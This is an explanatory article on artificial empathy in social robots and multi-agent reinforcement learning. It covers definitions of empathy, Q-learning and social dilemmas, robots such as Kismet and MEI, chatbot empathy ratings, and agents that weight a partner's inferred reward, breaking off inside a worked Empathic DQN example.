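# Artificial empathy in social robots and multi-agent reinforcement learning

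## What engineers mean by empathy, and what it would mean for care to emerge

Artificial empathy, also called computational empathy, is the attempt to build machines that recognize and respond to the feelings and needs of others. Research on it began in the early 1990s with robots and animated characters that interact with people face to face. Other researchers study simulated agents that learn by trial and error, to find out when the agents help one another. People in both fields talk about empathy and about helpfulness "emerging", but they often mean quite different things.

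A simple case helps to distinguish the meanings of "empathy". Two agents sit on either side of a mesh. One of them, the holder, has food within reach. Its partner is starving and will eat only if the holder passes something through. Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated nearly this scene in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, taking it from experiments on capuchin monkeys. If the holder passes the food, did it act out of empathy?

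### Five things that share a name

The English word "empathy" dates from 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". It has since gained at least five meanings relevant to artificial empathy.

The holder might become agitated just because the agent next to it is agitated, without registering where the agitation started, which is called emotional contagion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives the example of a newborn that cries on hearing another newborn cry, before it can properly tell itself from others. Contagion is the simplest form of affective empathy, which covers any case where another's state changes one's own emotional or bodily state. In the fuller forms, the observer also knows whose state it is.

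In cognitive empathy, the holder infers that its partner is starving and predicts what the partner will do about it, but the holder's own condition need not change. In concern for others, the holder gives weight to the partner's hunger in its decisions, and not only as a means to its own reward. Psychologists often call the human version sympathy or empathic concern. Prosocial behaviour is the act of passing the food through the mesh, whatever the motive or mechanism behind it.

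These can occur separately. A skilled manipulator has cognitive empathy but little of the rest. In a reply to Batson (2009), *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the primatologist Frans de Waal named the fraudster Bernie Madoff as someone who understood what others wanted in order to exploit them better. Batson, a social psychologist, added chess players and negotiators, who take an opponent's perspective in order to win. Similarly, an agent that holds food and can tell precisely how hungry another agent is would be well placed to demand something in return for it.

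A bystander who feels awful about someone else's suffering may still walk away. The feeling can turn into personal distress, which is about oneself, and leaving may be the easiest way to relieve it. Eric Stocks, another contributor to the exchange with Batson, reported that an unpleasant emotion caught from a victim is associated with helping only when there is no easier way to get rid of it.

A trader who sells food to a customer shows prosocial behaviour, but need not feel anything or mind if the customer goes hungry once the money runs out.

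Concern can also occur without shared feeling. Batson gives the example of an unconscious accident victim, for whom we can feel concern although the victim has no feeling to share. Concern does not always lead people to help, either. In experiments that Batson credits to Mark Sibicky and colleagues, some participants learned that helping would do short-term good but might cause long-term harm. Among these participants, those whom the researchers had led to feel empathic concern helped less.

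There is also empirical evidence for the separation. *Individual differences in emotion regulation* cites a study by Kanske and colleagues that measured affect sharing and the understanding of other minds in the same people, and found the two independent in behaviour and in the brain. But these responses tend to occur together in ordinary life, which makes them hard to tell apart empirically. At a funeral, for example, one may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the family feels, feel sorry for them and wish to be elsewhere.

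Batson and de Waal disagree about whether concern for others depends on sharing their feelings. De Waal puts automatic emotional resonance at the core of empathy, with concern built on top of it, and treats the distinction between self and other as secondary. Batson doubts that one must feel *as* another feels in order to feel *for* them. Tying an agent's state to its partner's is a natural first step towards concern if de Waal is right. If Batson is right, an engineer could skip that step, or could complete it and still have an agent that is distressed but not concerned for its partner.

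Engineers have usually defined empathy in ways that don't require concern for others. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) defines computational empathy by function, as simulating an empathic response by recognising emotional states and responding to them. *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* (Paiva, Leite and colleagues, 2017) finds no agreed definition and sorts the existing ones into affective, cognitive and mixed. It adopts one of de Waal's, which requires an agent to share another's emotional state, assess the reasons for it and take the other's perspective. A machine could fully meet either definition without giving the other's welfare any weight in its goals.

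In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with one part that predicts what a partner will do and a separate number, λ, that sets how much the partner's outcomes count when the agent chooses. The researchers fix λ from outside the agent. Many of the systems in this field contain a similar weight on others' outcomes.

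### Mirror neurons

Engineers who build empathy on a shared model of self and other often cite mirror neurons as the biological precedent. Researchers found these cells in 1992 in area F5 of the macaque brain, a region that helps control movement. The cells fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform one. Researchers have since recorded such activity directly from neurons in human surgical patients, according to *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*.

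Researchers dispute what mirror neurons contribute to empathy. An ambitious view is that they let us understand other people's actions and emotions by simulating them in ourselves. Critics such as Gregory Hickok reply that mirroring presupposes an understanding of the other person and so cannot provide it. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, a review of a decade of studies, concludes that mirror-neuron areas contribute to low-level processing, such as distinguishing types of grip, but not to inferring intentions. The mirroring itself also seems partial. *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions*, a macaque study, reports that these neurons mostly code a seen action differently from a performed one. Even if mirror neurons helped a monkey recognise hunger in another, that would not show whether the monkey cared about the other's hunger.

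### Learning by reward

Most of the simulated agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its world and picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. For the holder, the state might record whether it is hungry, the actions might be EAT and PASS, and the reward might be 1 for each step it is well fed.

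The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 2 if γ is 0.5. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) puts it, the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1.

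A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and learning means improving that rule. The *value function*, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines both. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

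It has to learn those numbers from experience. In Q-learning, one of the methods that *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers, the agent starts with guesses and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracket holds the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how far this difference moves the estimate. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates Q instead.

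An engineer can add the partner's hunger to the *state*, which gives the holder a rudimentary cognitive empathy. But Q sums the holder's *rewards*. If those depend only on the holder's own hunger, and the partner's starvation does not reduce them later, then eating has a higher value than passing the food whenever eating leaves the holder better fed, however accurately it perceives the partner's hunger. Yoshida and Man found this in simulation. Information about the partner in the state changes what the agent does only if it bears on something the reward already measures.

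### Several learners, and the social dilemma

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment. Each has its own reward function, but the next state, and so each agent's reward, depends on what all of them do. Formally, this setting is a Markov game. Learning in it is harder than learning alone because the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others, which change as those agents learn.

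Often the interests of the individual and the group conflict. The textbook version has two players who each either cooperate or defect, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists the four payoffs: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator; and S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Albarracin and colleagues use R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives the conditions for a social dilemma, which those numbers satisfy:

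- R > P and R > S: each player prefers mutual cooperation both to mutual defection and to being the sucker.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear): there is some reason to defect.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma both greed and fear apply, so a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two such players get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

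Real conflicts unfold over time, which a single choice between two options doesn't capture. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) therefore extended the idea to Markov games. It pairs policies that count as cooperating or defecting and enters the long-run payoffs of each pairing in the two-by-two table. If the table satisfies the inequalities from at least some starting states, the game is a *sequential social dilemma*. Because behaviour in such games comes in degrees, researchers have to set thresholds for what counts as cooperating, for instance on how aggressive a policy is.

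*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) sorts these games into two types. In a public goods dilemma, each agent is tempted to let others provide something all of them use. In a commons dilemma, each is tempted to take so much from a shared stock that it runs out.

### Two things "emerges" can mean

A claim that empathy or altruism emerged in a simulation may mean that *helpful behaviour* appeared without being directly rewarded, or that *concern for others* appeared without anyone specifying it. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does little to support it.

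Emergent helping is easy to get in principle. Suppose the two players above meet repeatedly, and one cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating with this partner is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 at every later step, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore worth more when γ exceeds one half. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions of this general kind for agents that learn, and finds that reinforcement learning can steer self-interested individuals towards cooperation when they value the future over short-term temptation. These agents received no reward for kindness, but each one's objective included only its own welfare, so they are traders in the sense used above.

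Every reinforcement learner pursues its own reward, but this doesn't rule out concern for others, because that reward can measure another agent's welfare. If an agent's score rises when its partner is fed, even if the agent gets nothing else from it, then the partner's welfare is part of what the agent pursues, and it seems perverse to call the agent selfish because the score is its own. Batson draws a similar line for humans, calling a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is the other's welfare.

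Batson's experiments also suggest a way to test for the difference. Participants watched someone receive electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place. Batson varied how much empathic concern they felt and how easily they could leave. Someone who only wants to end their own discomfort should leave when it is easy, but participants with high concern still helped. This doesn't prove that their motives were unselfish, because a selfish person might also help to avoid bad memories afterwards. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that high empathy blurs the boundary between self and other, and that this sense of oneness leads people to help.

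The test is cleaner with artificial agents. A researcher can read the reward function, remove whatever the agent gained by helping, and let it keep learning, since a trained habit may outlast its reward for a while. The researcher can then check whether the agent still passes food through the mesh. If the agent's discomfort depends on seeing its partner's hunger, the test should also let it look away.

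### Where another's welfare can enter

There are five places where the partner's hunger could get a grip on what the holder does.

1. The holder's reward or objective. A designer adds a term for the partner's welfare, or for some stand-in such as the partner's inferred goals or its freedom to act.
2. The holder's internal state. The partner's hunger changes the holder's own bodily variables, and the holder then looks after itself.
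3. The consequences of the holder's acts for its own reward. A fed partner will return the favour, or a starved one will be missed later.
4. The generalisation of values the holder learned about itself. Having learned that hunger is bad when it is the hungry one, its network carries the same valuation over to a state in which somebody else is hungry.
5. Selection among agents with different rewards. Agents that give some weight to others do better or leave more copies, and the weight spreads.

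The distinction between the reward and the internal state is not sharp, because a designer can compute the reward from the internal state. Social terms in a reward also don't always concern welfare. Reinforcement-learning researchers use "intrinsic motivation" for any interpretable term added to a reward function, according to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025). One such term that led to cooperation rewards an agent for having a large effect on what others do next, and an agent could earn that reward by harming others as well as by helping them.

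Generalisation or selection might produce concern that nobody specified, but both explanations have difficulties. The Q-learning rule works against generalisation. If feeding the partner brings an agent no reward, each such act yields less than predicted, and the update lowers the value the agent had generalised to it. Batson also doubts that human concern spreads outward from the self. He and his colleagues had undergraduate women read about an injured "Kayla", described as a fellow student, a small child, a dog or a puppy. They rated the student as most like themselves, yet reported the least concern for her: 4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson takes this as a sign that concern for strangers extends parental care. One reply to his essay pointed out that on this account the puppy should have drawn more concern than the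 grown dog, and that a child may simply need more help than a student does.

Selection at least has a precedent, since evolution produced concern in humans without a designer. De Waal cautioned, though, that even if the mechanism came from parental care, a survival advantage must still explain its extension to unrelated adults. In a simulation, the researcher usually decides which rewards the agents may have, so selection can set the size of an other-regarding weight, but only because somebody had already made that weight an option.

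For each approach, from the early social robots to large trained networks, we can therefore ask which of these five places it uses and who or what set the weight.

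## Robots that display empathy and robots meant to develop it

The earliest empathic machines recognised an emotion and displayed a fitting response. Rosalind Picard proposed affective computing in 1997, and the researchers who took it up have mostly tried to read people's emotions from their faces. Japanese engineers had begun a related programme, kansei engineering, in the 1980s, according to *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*. A robot that can classify a face as sad can choose a gentle reply over a cheerful one, which is useful and requires only a classifier and a rule.

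The best-known early robot of this kind was Kismet, an expressive robotic head that Cynthia Breazeal developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. Kismet had no language, but Lim and Yalçin credit it with responding appropriately through posture, tone of voice and facial expression. Breazeal also worked on getting it to recognise the tones that parents use with infants: approval, prohibition, comfort and bids for attention. The speaker's tone changed Kismet's emotional state, which showed on its face, and people watched its face to see whether it had understood them. Kismet also had a motivational system that kept certain of its own internal variables within a healthy range, but nothing in the design made the speaker's wellbeing matter to it.

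Later studies examined how such displays affect people. Iolanda Leite and colleagues studied children's long-term interaction with iCat, a tabletop robot with a cat's face that behaved empathically towards them. According to Lim and Yalçin's summary, the empathic behaviour could lengthen the interactions and improve the robot's scores for social presence, engagement, help (the support children felt they had received) and self-validation. In a controlled study, Christine Lisetti and colleagues compared an empathic virtual health counsellor with a neutral version and with plain text. Participants strongly preferred the empathic version, finding it more motivating, more enjoyable and safer.

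### What a rating of empathy measures

Such results are ratings, and the largest collection of them now comes from medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), a review in the *British Medical Bulletin*, covers 15 comparisons of chatbots with doctors, nurses and other staff. Typically, researchers took a question that a patient had emailed to a clinic or posted on Reddit, collected one answer from a professional and one from a chatbot, and asked raters who didn't know which was which to score both for empathy.

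A chatbot scored significantly higher in 13 of the 15 studies, and both exceptions were in dermatology. Howcroft and colleagues could pool 13 studies, all using ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, which are far behind the models now in use. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). That is about two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73% chance that the chatbot's answer would score higher in a head-to-head comparison. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports a similar gap of 1.02 across four studies that compared AI-assisted replies with those of physicians alone.

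The effect is large, but it is less clear what the ratings measure. The raters were not the patients who had asked the questions but clinicians, students, lay people or other patients standing in for them, and the ratings varied with the type of rater. In a study of questions about lupus, patients rated the chatbot's English answers 1.32 points higher than the rheumatologists' on a scale from 0 to 10, while rheumatologists acting as raters saw a difference of only 0.13. For the Chinese answers, the rheumatologists saw the larger gap, 0.48 compared with 0.18 for the patients.

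The questions put to raters were also crude. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single item. One item was "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", which doesn't separate empathy from friendliness. The only study with a validated scale, the ten-item CARE questionnaire, found an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest of any pooled study that favoured the chatbot. That study covered just four patient emails, so it is weak evidence, but it casts some doubt on the single-item results.

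The length of an answer also affects how empathetic it seems. In a study of questions about plastic surgery, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher for empathy than the professionals' answers, but its brief answers did not differ significantly from theirs. I think this is the most informative detail in the review for anyone interested in concern.

A long, patient answer takes up a doctor's evening but takes a chatbot almost no effort. Comparing their answers therefore gives credit for displaying care, regardless of what either gave up to do so.

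Empathy ratings also depend partly on who raters think is writing. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study by Anat Perry and colleagues of online emotional-support chats, in which people rated AI-assisted replies as more empathic than human ones until they learned that AI was involved, even though the wording had not changed.

Ratings like these are relevant to the medical definition of empathy. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the protocol for a 2026 review, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A chatbot can plausibly meet that definition. But the raters judged whether a text reads as if its writer understood and cared, so Bernie Madoff, de Waal's example of someone who understood his victims well, would presumably have scored highly too.

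### Asada's complaint, and his alternative

The roboticist Minoru Asada (2014), in *Towards Artificial Empathy*, objected to the way empathic robots came by their responses. A designer decided in advance how the robot should show empathy in one setting, and the result was hard to extend to any other. Lim and Yalçin describe a case that illustrates the problem. MAX, a virtual character that plays a game against a person, cheered when the person won. Cheering is a fine way for a friend to respond to good news, but players found it odd in an opponent. (They were still more irritated by a version of MAX with no emotions at all.)

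Asada's examples were two pioneering projects from Waseda University. WAMOEBA expressed emotions that depended on self-preservation, which it managed with simulated hormones. The humanoid WE-4RII had many facial expressions and gestures, driven by a model of instincts. Asada admired both projects for linking emotion to a robot's needs. But he could not see how either robot would come to share an emotion with a person, since the designers had specified almost everything the robots did.

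Asada had made the same complaint two years earlier with Nagai and Ishihara in *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?* (2012), which compared existing robots to a doctor who works out a patient's distress from medical knowledge. They wanted a robot more like a doctor whose own child is the patient, and who feels the distress directly. The example is a curious choice because, in their account, the first doctor operates successfully, while the second, who shares the patient's distress, often struggles to operate at all.

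In Asada's alternative, affective developmental robotics, designers specify as little as possible. The robot is meant to acquire empathy through having a body, learning and interacting with caregivers, in roughly the order he thinks infants acquire it. He hoped this would also test theories of child development.

The proposed path follows the growth of the distinction between self and other. At first the robot makes no such distinction, and its state synchronises with whatever is around it, which produces emotional contagion. Through turn-taking with a caregiver, it learns to tell its own actions and states from someone else's, which makes affective and cognitive empathy possible. Next it learns to suppress synchronisation, so it can recognise another's distress while being in a different state itself. This is how Asada understands sympathy and compassion. The robot then becomes able to observe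 itself as though it were another person. Asada's example is a listener who recognises that a piece of music is sad and enjoys it. Envy and schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune) come last, when the robot's emotion is the opposite of the other's.

Asada described a computational model that could explain the whole sequence, but acknowledged that "such a model does not yet exist". He had only separate projects, most of them at the early end of the sequence.

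The groundwork for emotional contagion was a simulated fetus built by Hiroki Mori and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, with 198 muscles driven by 198 neural oscillators. They placed it in a simulated womb, and a newborn version on a flat surface under gravity, to see whether orderly movements would emerge on their own. The simulation included no other agent, so it could not test contagion itself, but Asada thought that this kind of bodily rhythm could lead to mimicry, and mimicry to contagion.

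Yukie Nagai and colleagues built a robot that learned to distinguish itself from others as its vision, blurred at first, gradually sharpened. While its vision was blurred, the robot couldn't tell its own movements from a person's, so it linked both to the same motor commands. As its vision improved, it began to separate the two but kept the earlier links. Its commands were therefore associated with the sight of both its own actions and someone else's, which let it imitate. A robot could learn something like mirror neurons this way. Asada himself pointed out that this is a model of imitation, not of empathy.

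Some models captured part of cognitive empathy. In one, a robot learned to reconstruct a demonstrator's view of a scene from its own view. In another, by Yasutake Takahashi and colleagues, a robot used reinforcement learning to learn a value function, which estimates how valuable each state is for reaching a goal. The robot then watched a demonstrator and tracked how that value changed as the demonstrator moved. If the value kept rising, the demonstrator was probably pursuing that goal, even if the movements looked quite different from the robot's own. Watching others in this way improved the robot's recognition of their goals and sped up its own learning.

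Affective empathy had a working model too, in which the robot learned from a caregiver's face. Sympathy, compassion, self-observation, envy and schadenfreude had only diagrams, which Asada supported with evidence from humans, such as a brain-imaging study of envy. In 2012 he and his colleagues had planned to combine the face-learning model and the self-other model in Affetto, a robot with the face of a one- to two-year-old child. They also hoped to give a robot a concept of pain that went beyond a sensor reading. Two years later Affetto was still a platform for such experiments. Asada expected the later abilities to emerge from the earlier ones without anyone adding them, but the projects couldn't test this because different researchers had built them for different purposes.

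Concern for others would have to appear in the missing stages, but even the diagram leaves open whether it would. Compassion and schadenfreude draw on the same abilities: the robot must recognise that somebody is suffering and be in a different state itself. In Asada's account, they differ in social context, since hostile emotions may arise when two groups compete. A robot that completed his path could be sorry or pleased when someone fell over, depending on whether it saw that person as an ally or a rival. Development could therefore give the robot access to another's state without determining whether its other-regarding weight was positive or negative.

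### Learning feelings from a caregiver

An infant has to learn which facial expression goes with sadness, but it can't see its own face or feel what other people are feeling. Some developmental psychologists think parents teach this without meaning to. When a baby looks upset, the parent pulls an exaggerated upset face, so the baby sees an expression that matches what it is feeling at that moment. Psychologists call this intuitive parenting.

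Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007), in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting*, applied the idea to a learning robot with two inputs. The first was the robot's own internal state. Outside stimuli moved this state within an emotion space based on psychologist James Russell's model, whose main axes are pleasure and arousal. The second input was the face of a caregiver, who copied or exaggerated the robot's expressions.

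The learning was Hebbian, which means that a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. In its simplest form the rule is

Δw = η x y

where x is the activity of a unit that responds to some feature of the caregiver's face, y is the activity of a unit for the robot's internal state, w is the strength of the connection between them, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose that something unpleasant happens to the robot, its face shows it, and the caregiver copies the face. Both units are active, so the connection strengthens. After enough repetitions the sight of an unhappy face is sufficient to activate the unhappy state.

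After learning, the robot saw the caregiver's expression, entered a corresponding state and showed that state on its own face. Asada regards this as development from contagion into affective empathy. It looks closer to contagion, because the learned connection doesn't by itself mark the evoked state as somebody else's. The designers also built in more than his programme suggests. They took the space of possible emotions and the set of facial expressions from psychology, and left the robot to learn the links between them.

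This kind of Hebbian learning involves no reward, so the robot has no goal in matching the caregiver's state and no incentive to cheer the caregiver up.

Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno tied the learned feelings to the physical condition of their robot, MEI (short for "multimodal emotional intelligence"). In *The MEI Robot*, Lim and Okuno (2014) trained the robot's controller on voices alone, then used it to understand and express emotion in gesture and gait as well. In a later experiment, they gave MEI a simple "gut feeling" of either flourishing or distress, based on its battery or temperature. Lim and Yalçin compare the component that turns bodily readings into good or bad feelings to the insula, a brain region that monitors the state of the body.

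Human caregivers then spoke to MEI in the sing-song voice adults use with babies, with tones of comfort and approval. The robot matched its voice and movements to theirs in real time while training statistical models to link the sound of the voice to the robot's gut feeling. When MEI later heard new voices, it associated happy ones with flourishing 90% of the time and sad ones with distress 84% of the time. Guessing between the two feelings would be right about half the time. A robot trained with bids for attention could also recognise fear in adult voices. No earlier system had learned to recognise adults' emotions from baby talk alone.

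These are good results for recognition, but the 84% seems to depend on a resemblance between soothing and sad voices, which Lim describes in Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016). When MEI was distressed, it heard a caregiver's soothing voice, and the caregiver need not have been distressed. MEI learned to associate its own distress with that voice, which happens to sound roughly like the voice of a distressed person.

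Lim also reports that a robot learned to express distress differently depending on how its caregiver responded to it. If the caregiver said "poor robot" slowly and sorrowfully whenever the robot was in distress, the robot later expressed distress with slow speech and movements, much like sadness. If the caregiver scolded it, the robot later expressed distress intensely and aggressively, much like anger. So upbringing can shape how a robot shows a feeling without anyone scripting the display. Lim's comparison did not cover what a robot would do about another's distress, so it did not test whether upbringing affects concern.

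Breazeal's group came nearer to teaching a robot what to value. Their robot Leonardo learned from a person's tone of voice that a Cookie Monster toy was bad and a Big Bird toy was good. Such valuations can guide what a robot approaches and avoids, but Leonardo's were about toys, not the speaker's welfare.

### Empathy as something between robot and person

All these projects look for emotion inside the robot or treat its absence there as a limitation. Luisa Damiano, Paul Dumouchel and Hagen Lehmann think this is the wrong place to look. In *Towards Human–Robot Affective Co-evolution* (2015), they proposed treating emotions as relational rather than as individual states. On this view, people and robots can create new empathic processes together. Damiano and Dumouchel developed the idea in detail in *Emotions in Relation* (2020).

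Damiano and Dumouchel start from affective coordination, the mostly unconscious process in which two parties' expressions shape each other's intentions. If someone greets you coldly, you stiffen, they notice and become colder still, and by the end neither of you wants to spend more time together. They define an emotion as a moment that stands out in this process, for example because the exchange has settled at a fixed point or suddenly reversed. Being sad is then a little like being taller than someone, in that it is true of one person, but only because of that person's relations to others. They accept that this clashes with the everyday use of the word "emotion", and count that in the theory's favour.

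On this view, the question for robotics is whether a robot can coordinate affectively with people, which researchers can test for each robot. Damiano and Dumouchel regard "affective loop" robots as examples of this approach, since these robots continually adjust their expressions to the user's to involve the user more and more. They also think the approach changes how to judge simple robots such as Paro and Keepon. These robots are very poor models of an individual's emotional system because they have hardly any such system, but many current robots, when they interact with people, reproduce at least part of the real mechanism, in which each side's expressions alter what the other is disposed to do.

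Damiano and Dumouchel agree that robots are objects and that their designers borrow from puppetry, but they argue that a robot can still take part in the back-and-forth through which it and a person settle how they will act. In their view, this makes the exchange genuine, even if it is narrow and rigid. This is their reply to the objection that a puppet can also move us, though nobody thinks we have a two-way relationship with one. They also reject critics' blanket charge that emotional robots are deceptive, and would rather judge case by case how each robot affects the people who live with it.

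The view is harder to defend when helping requires a sacrifice from the robot. Suppose a companion robot's owner has fallen and can't reach the phone, and fetching it would drain the robot's low battery. The robot lowers its voice, matches the owner's distress, responds to every change in their breathing and keeps them calm. Then it returns to its charger, leaving the owner on the floor. Until it left, its affective coordination was excellent and the owner might well have rated it as empathic, even though it never fetched the phone.

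Damiano and Dumouchel offer material for an answer. They criticise game theory for taking the players' interests as given, when in life our liking or dislike for someone changes how heavily we weigh those interests. They describe affective coordination as coming before cooperation and helping to determine whether it happens. They add that exchanges with people sometimes change the robot's dispositions as well as the user's. Dumouchel has argued elsewhere that "sincerity is consistency", and by that standard a robot that consoles its owner and then leaves would not be sincere.

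If that is the answer, however, the exchange has to affect the robot's choices strongly enough to outweigh an empty battery, which smooth coordination alone doesn't guarantee. Whether it does depends on how the robot makes decisions, and one can't judge that from the quality of the conversation. The relational view may be right about what emotions are, but researchers could still have to find, or add, something inside the robot that gives weight to others.

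### Did any of these robots acquire a motive to help?

Lim and Yalçin's March 2026 chapter compares older systems, which were based on theories of empathy, with large language models, which learn empathic dialogue directly from text. The newer models produce impressive language but often lack the control and theoretical grounding of the older work, and it is still hard to make a robot's face, body and voice respond in real time. In their view, both approaches concentrate on expressing emotion and neglect feeling it.

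Lim and Yalçin think that authentic empathy would need the right history as well as the right features. A theme-park castle has towers and parapets, but it would be more convincing if craftsmen had built it with the old techniques. Similarly, a robot would have to learn its feelings through bodily experience and contact with people. A Roomba vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but nobody thinks it feels bad. Lim and Yalçin doubt that adding a table of unpleasant states and matching behaviours would change this.

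Even a robot that did feel bad might not want to help anyone. The robots in these experiments recognised emotions, matched them, expressed them or learned from them. None had to choose between its own interest and a person's, so the experiments couldn't show whether any robot had a motive to help, and the designs give little reason to expect one. iCat made supportive remarks because it was programmed to respond empathically. The robot of Watanabe and colleagues took on a caregiver's mood but had no goal of improving it.

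Asada identified much the same gap in robots like WAMOEBA, which act only to keep their bodies stable and so do best by sleeping unless something disturbs them. Such robots need another reason to act, and he suggested intrinsic motivation. He noted that researchers had barely studied how intrinsic motivation relates to empathy, and left open whether designers should build that motivation in explicitly.

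MEI is the most interesting case because it had come to link a sad voice with the same gut feeling as a failing battery. If an engineer now let MEI act to relieve its distress, it might comfort the person, but it might also leave the room or switch off its microphone, as Batson's bystanders could escape an unpleasant feeling by walking away. Lim and Yalçin worry about a worse version, in which a robot capable of pain tries to remove the sources of that pain, possibly including the people who came to it for empathy. To make such a robot helpful, its designer would have to make its distress end when the person's distress ended, not merely when the sound stopped.

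## Agents that act on another agent's inferred reward

An agent doesn't need to recognise emotions in order to help. It can estimate what another agent stands to gain or lose and count that in its own decisions. Most simulated agents of this kind maximise something like

own reward + w × estimate of the other's reward

where w is the other-regarding weight. The estimate is a form of cognitive empathy, and it is no use to the other agent unless w is above zero. But a large w does not help without a good estimate. In the mesh example, the holder would go to great trouble to give its partner something the partner doesn't want.

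Estimating another agent's reward is hard because rewards are private. An agent can see its partner eat, but not the number that the partner's reward function returns. It can estimate that number from its own rewards, assuming that other agents are like it, or from its partner's behavior.

### Finding out what a hidden partner likes

In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) started from the safety problem that a machine rewarded when people smile may force them to smile. They proposed that an "infant" machine should instead work out what "mature" agents, such as humans, value, and adopt those values. Much of the paper concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment and needs far too much computation to run. Potapov and Rodionov also tested the idea on two simple learners in a small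 simulated world.

Both agents' actions affected which state came next, and each agent had its own rewards, r₁ and r₂. The first agent's task was to maximise r₁ + r₂ without ever receiving r₂ or seeing what the second agent did. It repeated one action in a given state for a while, counted how often that state came up, then did the same with another action. Because the second agent was pursuing its own reward, it tended to steer back to states in which the first agent did something that suited it. If the state came up more often under one action, the second agent probably preferred that action.

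The first agent added these relative frequencies to its own reward as estimates of what each action was worth to its partner. The partner earned least when the first agent pursued only r₁. It earned almost as much when the first agent used its estimates as when the first agent received r₂ directly. The first agent's own reward fell, which Potapov and Rodionov considered acceptable.

This is a good result for such a crude estimate, but it depends on a partner that can influence which states recur. Counting visits would give no information about a partner that couldn't move. The designers also set the weight on the partner's reward themselves, by choosing to add the two rewards together.

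In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a learned value could outlast the reward that produced it. During training, one action carried a "social" penalty of 100. They then removed the penalty and changed all the other rewards at random. In the simplest environment, an ordinary learner began ending up in the bad state again, 30.2% of the time. An agent designed to preserve the value, by storing its old Q-values and adding them to its reward, ended up there only 2.1% of the time, the same as an agent that still received the penalty.

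### Empathic DQN: swapping places

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a Q-learner that uses a neural network to estimate its Q-values. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, extended it with a version of the golden rule. Their agent has two networks. One estimates ordinary, self-interested Q-values, and the other, Q_emp, chooses what the agent does. Each step of learning goes as follows:

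1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_emp, apart from some random exploration.
2. It observes its reward r and the next state s′, and updates the ordinary Q-network as any selfish learner would.
3. It constructs a swapped state, s_swap, in which it stands where the other agent is and the other agent stands in its place.
4. It finds the highest Q-value available in the swapped state. This is what the agent would expect to earn in the other's position, and it serves as the estimate of the other's prospects.
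5. It mixes the two values into a target and adjusts Q_emp towards it.

The targets for the two networks are

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

y_emp = β y + (1 − β) γ max Q(s_swap, a′)

Here β is the selfishness parameter. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it considers only the other agent.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a decision. A robot shares a room with a cat, and when they collide, whichever was above the other does the harm. The robot earns 1 per step, γ is 0.9 and β is 0.5. If the robot moves to the square above the cat, it reaches a state that its ordinary network values at 9, because the robot is safe there. In the swapped state the robot is underneath, which the network values at only 4. So

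y = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1

y_emp = 0.5 × 9.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 6.35

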